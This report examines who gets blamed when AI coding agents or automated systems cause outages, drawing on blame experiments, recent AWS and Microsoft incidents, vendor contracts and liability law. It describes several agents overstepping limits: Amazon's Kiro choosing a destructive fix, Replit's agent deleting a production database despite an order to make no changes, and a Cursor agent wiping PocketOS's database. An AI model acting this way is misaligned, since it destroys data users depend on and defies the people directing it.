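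The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

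Tempe fits Elish's theory less well than the two earlier accidents. Vasquez had a working brake, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, then failed to check how she was doing it. A person can be at fault and still take more than their share of the blame. The format of NTSB reports encourages this, because the agency names a single probable cause and lists everything else as contributing. The agency's chair called the crash "the last link in a long chain" of decisions by Uber.

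*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a legal counterpart to the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator becomes a "liability sink" because they are often the easiest person to sue. Cloud engineers face less of this risk because customers have a contract with the company and rarely know the engineers' names.

### How people split blame in experiments

If Elish is right about public perceptions, people who read about an accident should blame the human more than the machine. In an experiment on cars driven jointly by a person and a computer, Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the computer less when both had made a mistake. An earlier version, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), stresses that the machine still got substantial blame, often as much as a human in the same role. In two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each,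 *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that participants blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally, but gave the humans more responsibility for what should happen next.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiments. British and American participants read about a bank hack, in versions that differed in who chose it. The AI carried out the hack in the first three versions below, while in the last two a person did so on the AI's instructions. About 160 people scored blame from 0 to 100 for the first three versions, and about 160 others did so for the last two.

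| Version | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

The second version is closest to the Kiro case as the employees described it, because the engineers set a harmless goal and the agent chose a destructive way to reach it. Participants blamed the AI more, which is the opposite of what Elish's argument would suggest. But they also judged humans more harshly than AI in the same position. A person who merely asked for money scored 50, while an AI that did so scored 26.

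When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the story, participants also held the user less responsible but hardly changed their view of the AI. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, lowered the user's blame score from 50 to 28. A company statement that mentions only a user and a role may therefore leave the user with more blame than a fuller account would, even if everything in it is true.

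Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, looked at what people do when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that built and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. In one of the four cases, a restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server and asks it to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old data without asking. Most of that data belongs to a neighbour, who had set up the shared account and ignored two emails recommending backups.

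About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had started with the same split: 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI.

| Juror's second answer | Victim | Company | User |
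|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all of the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Blame shifts to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The third juror blamed the company less than before, even though the company's AI could no longer be assigned any of the blame. Of the answers that had given the AI some fault, 73 percent shifted part of it to the victim or the user. Much of this shift only increased the remaining shares in proportion, as with the second juror, and only 27 percent of answers shifted more than that. So the 73 percent figure is evidence of unfairness only if the company should answer for everything its AI does. One juror thought it should: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

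In the deleted-data case, jurors gave the neighbour an average of 41 percent of the fault once the AI was excluded, even though he was the victim. He had set up the access that let the agent reach his data, much as someone at Amazon had set up the role, although Amazon had also built the agent.

These two studies seem to disagree about how readily people blame AI. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors assigned it no fault, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it high blame scores. The different methods probably explain much of this. The jurors had learned a legal definition of fault, and any share they assigned to the AI reduced what was left for the other parties. Carro and Lagnado's participants scored each party separately, so they could blame everyone heavily.

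Other results conflict too. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, and a healthcare study in which people blamed humans and AI about equally. They say a 2021 experiment by Stuart and Kneer found less blame for a robot than for a person, but Nguyen and colleagues say it found roughly similar blame. There seems to be no general tendency to blame the human more than the machine, or the reverse. Participants in the two 2026 studies and in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues were not asked about an employer that had chosen the agent and set its permissions.

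Some software developers take the blame willingly. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) covers four prominent developers, who all hold the human responsible for the outcome. Armin Ronacher treats every line as his own responsibility, and Simon Willison calls it a "dereliction of duty" to hand over code without proof that it works. This standard suits people who can choose their tools and decide when the work is ready, but an engineer under a company mandate may not have those choices.

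### The computer as scapegoat

People can also blame a machine to protect themselves. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes this as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer failures. The others are that too many people contribute to a system, that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while denying liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) applies all four to machine learning.

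Nissenbaum argues that when people make a computer the scapegoat, they stop looking for other explanations and underestimate the part that humans played. She compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the harm but had no intentions. The comparison fits a coding agent less well, because a bullet doesn't choose what to hit. Cooper and colleagues allow that a system may be said to make a choice, but deny that this makes it a moral agent.

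Blaming either the operator or the AI can protect the people who let agents inherit permissions or decided that the agents' changes didn't need a second approval. Explanations like "the engineer made a mistake" and "the AI went rogue" leave those people out, yet sound complete enough to end the discussion.

### Who gains from each explanation

A company that sells a coding agent has a reason to prefer user error as an explanation. Customers can tell themselves that they would be more careful, but they can't do much about an agent that makes destructive choices. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a review by the researcher Christoph Treude of the contract terms for nine AI coding tools. The terms also made users responsible for the correctness of the output, however autonomously the tool had produced it.

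*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how American carmakers supported the view that crashes were isolated cases of reckless driving, until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to the cars. Companies may also praise a machine's independence when selling it and stress the user's responsibility when it fails. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that Tesla drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but could not abdicate responsibility. Kiro's "Autopilot" mode comes with a similar warning.

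The "user" was Amazon's own employee, so blaming the user embarrassed Amazon as an employer and cloud provider, but it protected Kiro.

An employee may prefer to blame the agent, since that looks better in a performance review than admitting they didn't check the role. Blaming the agent also helps anyone who already opposes mandatory AI use, and critics of AI get a more striking story from a machine that deletes a live system than from a badly written permission. A rival gains if customers distrust Kiro in particular but loses if they distrust agents in general, so it would do best to say that its own agent would have asked first. Companies that sell code review or monitoring benefit in both cases.

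Statements against the speaker's interests are more useful than guesses about motives. Amazon admitted that its tool was involved and that a role was misconfigured, and the employees who criticised the AI tools admitted that their colleagues had let the agent work without intervention. These admissions are more credible than Amazon's "not AI" claim or any employee's suggestion that the tools were the main problem.

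### Does the Kiro case fit?

Amazon's public explanation closely matches Elish's description. Amazon blamed a person by calling the cause "user error", and it cleared the technology by adding "not AI". Neither phrase refers to the design that let Kiro act with all of the engineer's permissions. Amazon also blamed the misconfigured role, but presented it as part of the user's error. Yet an engineer who misunderstood the role probably had less control than it seemed.

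The outcome fits much less well, because Amazon did not name the engineer and there are no reports that it punished anyone. Operators in Elish's cases faced national headlines, and Vasquez faced a criminal charge. An anonymous "user" in a press statement may suffer nothing worse than embarrassment among colleagues, though outsiders probably would not hear about a bad performance review.

The press also behaved differently. After Three Mile Island, official statements and newspapers stressed the operators' mistakes. In the Kiro case, Amazon blamed a person while many headlines blamed the AI, including one in Tom's Hardware about an "AI coding bot blunder". Timing may also have mattered. The story came out two months after the outage, when Amazon had already written its internal postmortem, which by Elish's reasoning should have made a crumple zone less likely. But the postmortem stayed private,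 so the public debate was no better informed than it would have been the day after the outage.

Amazon's decision to require peer review is weaker evidence against a crumple zone than it may seem, because a company can repair a system and still let a person take the public blame for its failure. The decision shows that Amazon saw a fault in its process as well as in one person's behaviour. But the commission on Three Mile Island also recommended changes to control rooms, and many people went on blaming the operators.

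Kroll and colleagues give a reason to look past both the engineer and the agent. Drawing on research into disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they argue that people inside the organisations usually knew about the dangers beforehand, but business pressure or poor communication stopped them from acting. They therefore reject the common belief that such disasters are freak accidents. For instance, Boeing told regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked on a military plane, and did not tell pilots about key differences. The senior AWS employee who called the AI-related outages foreseeable was speaking in hindsight, and there is no public evidence of an earlier warning.

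Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI companies pass responsibility for safety to front-line developers and users by relying on them to monitor what the systems do. A company does this when it tells an engineer to configure Kiro's permissions and read its prompts, unless it also gives the engineer narrow access roles and enough time to do the work.

Their approach is vulnerable to Nissenbaum's first barrier, because if an outage came from the whole system of people, software and incentives, everyone involved can blame everyone else. Kroll and colleagues partly address this by asking organisations to make responsibilities traceable and to give senior staff specific duties for safety. At Amazon, that would mean identifying who decided that agents could inherit an engineer's permissions, and who could have changed that before December.

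## Major outages blamed on AI-written code or layoffs

In the Kiro case, Amazon and its employees at least agree that engineers were using an agent. After several larger outages, people blamed AI-written code or layoffs within about a day, before anyone outside the company knew what had failed.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat and Venmo began in Northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. In its public summary, AWS traced it to a race condition, a fault that appears only when programs act in a certain order. The programs maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One copy of a program was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

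Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but by then the system that starts virtual servers had collapsed under a backlog, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it.

AWS described ordinary automation and did not mention AI. It also did not say who wrote the faulty logic or when, so its account doesn't rule out AI-written code, but there is no evidence of it.

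The better-known suspicion was that AWS had lost the experienced engineers who would have recognised the problem sooner. Corey Quinn argued this in The Register on the day of the outage, citing the 75 minutes or so between AWS's first public notice and its naming of DynamoDB. But a company may publish a finding well after its engineers reach it. AWS later wrote that its engineers had found the source of the failure about 50 minutes after it began.

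Most of the 15 hours was also spent on recovery rather than diagnosis. Veteran engineers might have recovered the virtual servers faster, but AWS's S3 restart in 2017 was slow too, because the company had not done one for years. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts eight days after the October outage, so only earlier departures could have affected it.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that several Amazon engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in "Sev2s", incidents that staff must handle quickly to prevent an outage. Amazon disputed that the cuts had led to more outages. Both could be right, since a Sev2 that engineers fix in time doesn't become an outage. A team may also see more incidents because it has taken over another team's systems, even if the total hasn't changed. Amazon could test the engineers' claim by comparing the number of Sev2s for the same systems before and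 after the cuts, but it hasn't published those counts.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes on 12 November 2026 in an outage that lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on 14 November, and some of its planned repairs will run into 2027, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

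Speculation that layoffs had something to do with the Microsoft 365 outage began almost at once. Leong (2026) reported it on 13 November in *Microsoft's Historic 365 Outage Nears 24 Hours After Deep Workforce Cuts*, and Newsweek published *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce* (Stevenson, 2026) the same day. Less than three weeks earlier, Microsoft had offered about 60,000 of its 223,000 employees the chance to leave voluntarily. Newsweek's headline exaggerates the planned cut, because 60,000 is the number of employees who could accept the offer. Neither journalist had evidence of a link between the outage and job cuts.

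On 13 November, Microsoft blamed the outage on an earlier network capacity upgrade. Two days later, in its *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), it instead blamed a fix prepared specifically for its gateway servers, which handle traffic between users and several Microsoft 365 services. The fix made tasks inside Windows compete for a lock, which only one task can hold at a time. Under heavy load, this used up a server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding.

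Microsoft had begun deploying the fix in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they mostly used machines with fewer processor cores, where the competition is less severe.

About 15 hours before the outage, an automated system moved Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also carried Exchange Online. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server would carry about 16 percent more traffic than usual if the load were spread evenly (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to fail, and automation sent their users to other servers, which failed in turn. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. At 80 percent, each remaining server would have faced five times its normal share of traffic.

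Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, kept the defect as the cause and listed reduced capacity, the shift of Teams traffic and peak load as the conditions that triggered it. It said that these conditions were within normal limits, even in combination, and would have caused no disruption without the defect. This makes the defect a but-for cause, and it fits Halpern's point that people pick out whatever seems abnormal as the cause. But Microsoft's preliminary report had described another abnormal condition, a separate problem that stopped the barriers between regions from containing the failure. Without that problem, the same defect might have caused a regional outage instead of a global one.

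### Who wrote the July fix

When Microsoft explained the root cause in its preliminary report, it did not say whether a person or an AI tool wrote the fix, and there appears to be no other public statement about this.

Microsoft's denial does not settle whether AI was involved. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, the company called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" on 13 November, in the same post that blamed a capacity upgrade. That may have been a loose description of the July fix, which also changed Microsoft's network gateway. Or Microsoft may not yet have traced the fix's history, in which case it could not have known who wrote it.

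"Not related to AI / agents" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no agent took an action that day, that no AI tool had written the code, or both. A sentence in the final report about how the fix was written would have removed the doubt.

Even if AI wrote the fix, the tests would have missed the same defect in human code, because the lab machines had too few cores. Blaming AI would require a reason to think a person would have written the fix differently, and it would leave out the people who chose the test machines.

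### Whether layoffs contributed

Job cuts could contribute to an outage by leaving too few people to check a change, or by removing the people who would have repaired the system fastest. Microsoft deployed the defect months before it made its exit offers in the autumn, so the offers cannot explain how the defect got in.

Microsoft had also announced 4,800 job cuts on 6 July, the same month it began deploying the fix. Most of the cuts fell on Xbox and gaming, according to Endicott's *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done* (2026), so they probably didn't affect many of the engineers who looked after email gateways. In explaining the cuts at the time, Microsoft said the jobs were "not being replaced by AI", according to Betz's *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'* (2026). Microsoft does not appear to have said whether the cuts affected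 the outage. Newsweek asked for comment but published its story without a reply.

It is more plausible that lost experience slowed the recovery. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) summarises internal memos about the response that Reuters obtained. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats because the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across different tracking systems. One executive compared the conditions to a "fog of war". Engineers who knew those systems well might have found the data sooner, but the memos, as summarised, describe a problem with tools rather than a shortage of people.

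Microsoft's technical explanation also accounts for much of the delay. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed servers that came back. Companies can usually undo a recent change quickly, but this defect was months old and the normal ways of reversing a change did not work, according to a post by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna quoted in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Engineers had to write an update and apply it to groups of servers before restarting them.

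Microsoft plans to use more AI agents to help diagnose future failures, aiming to resolve global incidents within an hour. Landymore presents this plan as ironic, but nobody has shown that AI contributed to the outage.

### Flights, banks and the NSA

In the week that began with the Microsoft failure, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their money, Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that a network fault had caused the grounding, the longest in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

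A different explanation soon emerged for some of the outages. Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that hurried software patches had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Banks and agencies were using AI models to find security flaws in their own software and wanted to fix them before attackers with similar models could find them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun.

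*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) adds a named source. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". This may not be independent confirmation, because the senator's staff could have heard this claim in the same private talks. The Associated Press provides better support for the NSA case, reporting that the director of national intelligence also attributed that outage to patching.

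| Outage | Early suspicion | Stated or reported cause | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Departures of senior engineers slowed the response | Race condition in address-management software | Whether more experienced staff would have recovered it faster |
| Microsoft 365 | Layoffs, AI | Defect in a July fix, exposed by load and reduced capacity | Who or what wrote the fix |
| FAA | Cyberattack, AI | Network fault | What led to the fault |
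| Banks | Cyberattack, AI | Hurried patches, according to unnamed sources and a senator's office | Which patches, and at which banks |
| NSA | Cyberattack, AI | Hurried patches, according to the director of national intelligence | Who wrote, tested and approved them |

Officials also said the outages were not connected. This is compatible with the patching explanation if they meant that no single fault or attacker caused them, since several organisations could each have broken something different while rushing to patch.

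The evidence doesn't support applying this explanation to Microsoft. The company called its July change a "fix", which sounds like a security patch, but didn't say what it was meant to fix. Microsoft also took several weeks to deploy the change, so it doesn't seem to have been rushed.

### From an AI-found flaw to an outage

Suppose an AI model finds a security flaw in software on Ana's servers. The software's maker writes a patch, and Ana's manager wants it installed that night. Ana skips a test, installs the patch, and the order-tracking page goes down. Nobody would have rushed if the model had not found the flaw, but the model didn't write the code that failed or run the command that installed it.

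In the terms used for the March outages, this is mainly a problem of volume. Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed a record 1,400 or so security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outage (an invented figure) and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one outage a month would rise from 1.7 to 13 percent, even though each fix would be no worse than before. The real increase may be smaller, because many fixes arrive in one bundle that a company can test together.

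An AI tool might also have written the patch, or an agent might have installed it with Ana's permissions. The public reports on the banks and the NSA don't say whether either happened. Forlini asks whether an AI tool overstated how serious the flaws were, or recommended changes in bulk that a person approved without checking. If so, AI's bad advice was a more direct cause than its discovery of the flaws.

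Some of the experts Forlini quotes blame how companies check changes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, says someone approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That person lacks the information an approver must have to be blamed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says staff don't always have time to test updates, so they may lack the necessary time too.

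That would shift much of the blame to the managers who set the pace, but they can have good reasons for hurrying. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. A bank that waits a week to test a patch may leave a flaw open to attackers for a week. The decision to hurry a patch may therefore have been sound even if the patch causes an outage, although the outage may be evidence of a bad testing system. Bank of America has 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, so it at least recognised that its staff needed help.

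### Why the guesses spread

Technology companies have given customers reason to suspect AI during an outage by publicizing how much of their code it writes. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories, and AWS advertised that agents wrote every line of its Emulator.

The more of a company's code AI writes, the more likely a critic who blames AI for an outage is to be right by luck. If AI writes 30 percent of the code and its code fails as often as human code, a critic who blames AI for every fault will be right about who wrote the faulty code roughly 30 percent of the time.

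Companies also take longer to find causes than readers will wait. Microsoft published its final report eight days after the outage began, but the articles about layoffs appeared within a day. Someone who read only the early coverage would know about the exit offers but not the cores in the test machines.

A cluster of outages can also be a coincidence. Suppose major outages happen independently, at an average rate of one a week (again an invented figure). The number in any week then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4 percent. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the 52 weeks has five or more is about 17 percent, and it is higher still if any seven-day period counts. A week like the one in November would be unusual but not hard to explain by chance. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one, so a bank outage that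 might otherwise have gone unnoticed becomes national news.

The possibility of chance does not rule out a shared cause, and patching may well have been one. *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) goes much further. Allen, an engineer at the Wharton School, ties the outages to hype about AI, which he says has led executives to make bad decisions, weakened government security and made engineers less sharp. He admits that he has approved code he should have reviewed more thoroughly. His account of his own habits is believable, but it isn't evidence about any of the November failures.

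### What would count as evidence

Different claims about AI or layoffs need different evidence:

- For AI-written code, a record of who or what wrote the faulty change, made when it was written. Google's tools keep such records. Authorship alone would not show that AI made the fault more likely.
- For an agent's action, the agent's command history and the log entry for the change, with times that match the start of the failure.
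- For a hurried patch, the name of the patch, proof that its installation came before the failure, and ideally a recovery after someone removed it. Blaming AI also requires evidence that AI found the flaw and that the discovery shortened the testing.
- For layoffs, a departure that came before the mistake or the slow response, and a task that went undone or took longer because of it. An overall headcount is not enough.

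By this standard, the claims about AI-written code and layoffs at Microsoft are unproven. The patching explanation is better supported, at least for the NSA, but no published patch or log confirms it.

Microsoft's denial about AI needs evidence too, and no outside auditor has checked it. The company has an interest in the answer, and Lamanna, who explained the outage to the public, is in charge of its Copilot assistant and its agents. There is still reason to trust much of the account, because Microsoft admitted to writing the defect, testing on the wrong machines and having recovery systems that could not cope, none of which flatters it. These admissions support its explanation of how the servers failed, but they don't show who wrote the fix. Microsoft's engineers could probably find that out from the code's version history.

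## What contracts and law say about who answers

A cloud provider's contract usually determines in advance what customers can recover, whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake. If Microsoft found out who or what wrote its July fix, its customers' right to recover losses would probably not change. Other law matters mainly for people who never signed the contract and for losses that a contract can't exclude.

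### What AWS will pay for

Suppose Ana's order-tracking page goes down for 13 hours. Shoppers can't tell whether AWS broke one of its own services or Ana's agent deleted the page while AWS was working normally, but the contract treats the two cases very differently.

If AWS broke its own service, Ana's company can ask for a credit. AWS's service terms (2026) set the basic credit at whatever AWS charged for the period when the service was unavailable. A shop that pays $7,300 a month for a service pays about $10 an hour, so it would get back $130 for a 13-hour outage, even if it lost $50,000 in sales (invented figures). Agreements for particular services can offer larger credits, but AWS calculates those from the customer's bill too, not the loss. AWS's customer agreement (2026) excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and customers. It also limits AWS's total liability to what the customer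 paid for the services involved over the previous 12 months.

The credit for the December outage would have been close to nothing, because customers can view their costs in Cost Explorer for free. The affected customers may also have had different terms, since local partner companies operate AWS's regions in mainland China.

If Ana's agent deleted the page, her company gets no credit, because AWS was never unavailable. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. They are also responsible for backups. If shoppers sued AWS over the missing page, Ana's company would generally have to defend AWS and cover its losses.

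The customer agreement also treats customers as having done anything they permit a "person or entity" to do. A lawyer could argue that a coding agent is neither. But the *Responsible AI Policy* (AWS, 2025) makes customers responsible for all "actions taken" based on their use of AWS's AI services, and the service terms list Kiro among them.

AWS does accept the risk of copyright claims over code from paid versions of Kiro. It will defend the customer and pay any award, with no cap. A customer is therefore much better protected if Kiro copies a stranger's code than if it deletes the customer's own database. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a September 2026 revision of the Kiro terms that dealt with detecting abuse and did not change this arrangement.

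### What other agent makers accept

Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for businesses, customers who let the tool run code without review accept all the risks, including "system outages, software defects, data loss". Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for individuals contain the same clause. They also limit the company's liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

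Replit, whose agent builds apps that the company then hosts, sets similar limits in its agreement for business customers. Under the February 2026 version, Replit will pay no more than 12 months' fees and nothing for business interruption (Replit, 2026).

| | AWS (Kiro) | Anysphere (Cursor) | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's actions | Customer | Customer, explicitly so for code run without review | Customer, for all activity under the account |
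| Losses the vendor excludes | Lost profits, unavailability beyond credits | Lost profits and other indirect losses (individual terms) | Lost profits, loss of use, business interruption |
| Most the vendor will pay | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100 (individual terms) | 12 months' fees |

In its documentation, Replit takes responsibility for generating code, for the agent's harness and for backing up databases that Replit manages. Users are responsible for their prompts, for reviewing code and for approving sensitive actions. Replit tells them to treat approval as "a real review, not a click-through".

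That division helps in deciding who should do what, but it is less helpful after something has gone wrong. If the agent words a request badly, the user approves it and the backup then fails, each side has neglected something on its list. Replit promises business customers that its platform will perform materially as documented, so a customer could argue that a failed backup broke that promise, though the cap would still apply.

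Vercel, a company that hosts websites, rewrote its terms in June 2026 because developers were giving AI tools direct access to their accounts. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) makes customers responsible for any outside tool they connect, and for what Vercel's own AI does on their behalf. The company justifies holding customers responsible for its own AI's mistakes by saying that their settings and permissions determine what the AI may do.

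This is the argument from permission again, and it works much better as a contract term than as a moral argument because the customer agreed to the term. Vercel also has a practical reason for its rule on outside tools, since it is "unable to determine which actions were or weren't within your knowledge".

Cognition, which makes the Devin agent, disclaims liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for a customer's "acceptance of or failure to review Output". A customer therefore bears the loss whether they approved the agent's work or never looked at it. How carefully someone reviewed the work before approving it matters far less for allocating losses under these contracts than it does for moral blame.

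### Replit, PocketOS and Amazon

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building. Lemkin said he had told the agent to make no more changes. Replit both supplied the agent and hosted the data, so it was clear which company he should complain to.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion should not have been possible. He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to Dhaka Stream. Lemkin welcomed the improvements Replit announced, but warned that agents "cannot be trusted" and that users must know exactly what data an agent can reach.

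Replit separated development databases from production ones. In a December 2025 article, it noted that an agent's user may not know why the separation matters. That is a good reason for the vendor to set this limit itself, though Replit still makes users responsible for approving sensitive actions.

The second case involved more companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) relays the account of Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, encountered a login credential mismatch during a routine task. It deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

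When asked to explain its actions, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, in what Crane called a "written confession". Such an explanation is weak evidence of why an agent acted. Crane did not put all the blame on the agent, saying that the industry was connecting agents to production faster than it was building safeguards.

Mallett reports no admission of fault by any vendor and wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Anthropic supplied the model, Anysphere made Cursor, and a separate company hosted the database.

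| Outage | Agent's maker | Host | User | Who was blamed, and what changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon blamed its user and a misconfigured role, then required peer review |
| Lemkin's app, July 2025 | Replit | Replit | Lemkin | Replit accepted fault and separated its databases |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Anysphere, with Anthropic's model | Another company | PocketOS | Crane blamed weak safeguards across the industry; Mallett reports no changes by the vendors |

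Car rental businesses lost access to their bookings during the PocketOS outage, and their contracts were with PocketOS. If PocketOS owed them compensation, it would have had trouble passing the cost on. Under Anysphere's terms, PocketOS bore the whole loss if the agent was running code without review. A small company can owe its customers money that it struggles to recover from its suppliers, unless its customer contracts also limit its liability.

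Amazon could not have passed the cost on to another company either, whether it blamed Kiro or the user, because Kiro was its own product.

### Employers and software "agents"

If an outsider had a valid claim, Amazon would still be responsible for "user error" by its employees. Under the ordinary rule of vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An engineer who starts Kiro to repair an AWS service is acting in the course of their work. The employer can also be liable for its own carelessness, such as giving everyone a role with overly broad permissions.

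An injured outsider can often sue the engineer as well as the company, but the company has far more money. California's Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. Engineers therefore risk their reputation or their job more than their savings.

A company is still bound by its promises to customers when it delegates the work. If Ana's employer has promised customers to keep a page running, it must do so whether an employee, a contractor or a coding agent maintains the page.

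Liability rules outside contract fit coding agents less well. Vicarious liability requires a careless employee, and software is not one. Nor is it an "agent" in the legal sense, since the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Someone suing Ana's employer would therefore normally have to show that a person or company was careless in choosing the coding agent, setting its permissions or supervising it.

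Replacing an employee with an agent can therefore reduce the employer's liability. If an employee carelessly deletes a customer's files, the employer is liable even if it trained and supervised that employee well. If an agent deletes them and everyone had taken reasonable care, the employer may not be liable for negligence. That would be a legal counterpart to Matthias's responsibility gap, although a contract could still make the employer pay.

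### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to defend itself by treating software as a separate actor. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of buying their ticket, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights, and Air Canada refused the discount.

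In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This argument would be odd even for human staff, since companies are commonly liable for what their representatives tell customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

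Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Having a chatbot was not enough to make the airline liable. Moffatt also had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the advice was misleading, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

The decision supports the principle that a company can't treat its own software as a separate party. But it does not bind other courts, and it concerns advice to a consumer. It also leaves open how a contract might have changed the result, because Air Canada claimed that its terms protected it but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. A cloud provider would very likely submit its customer agreement.

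### California's ban on one defence

California has put a similar principle into statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, added the section, effective 1 January 2026.

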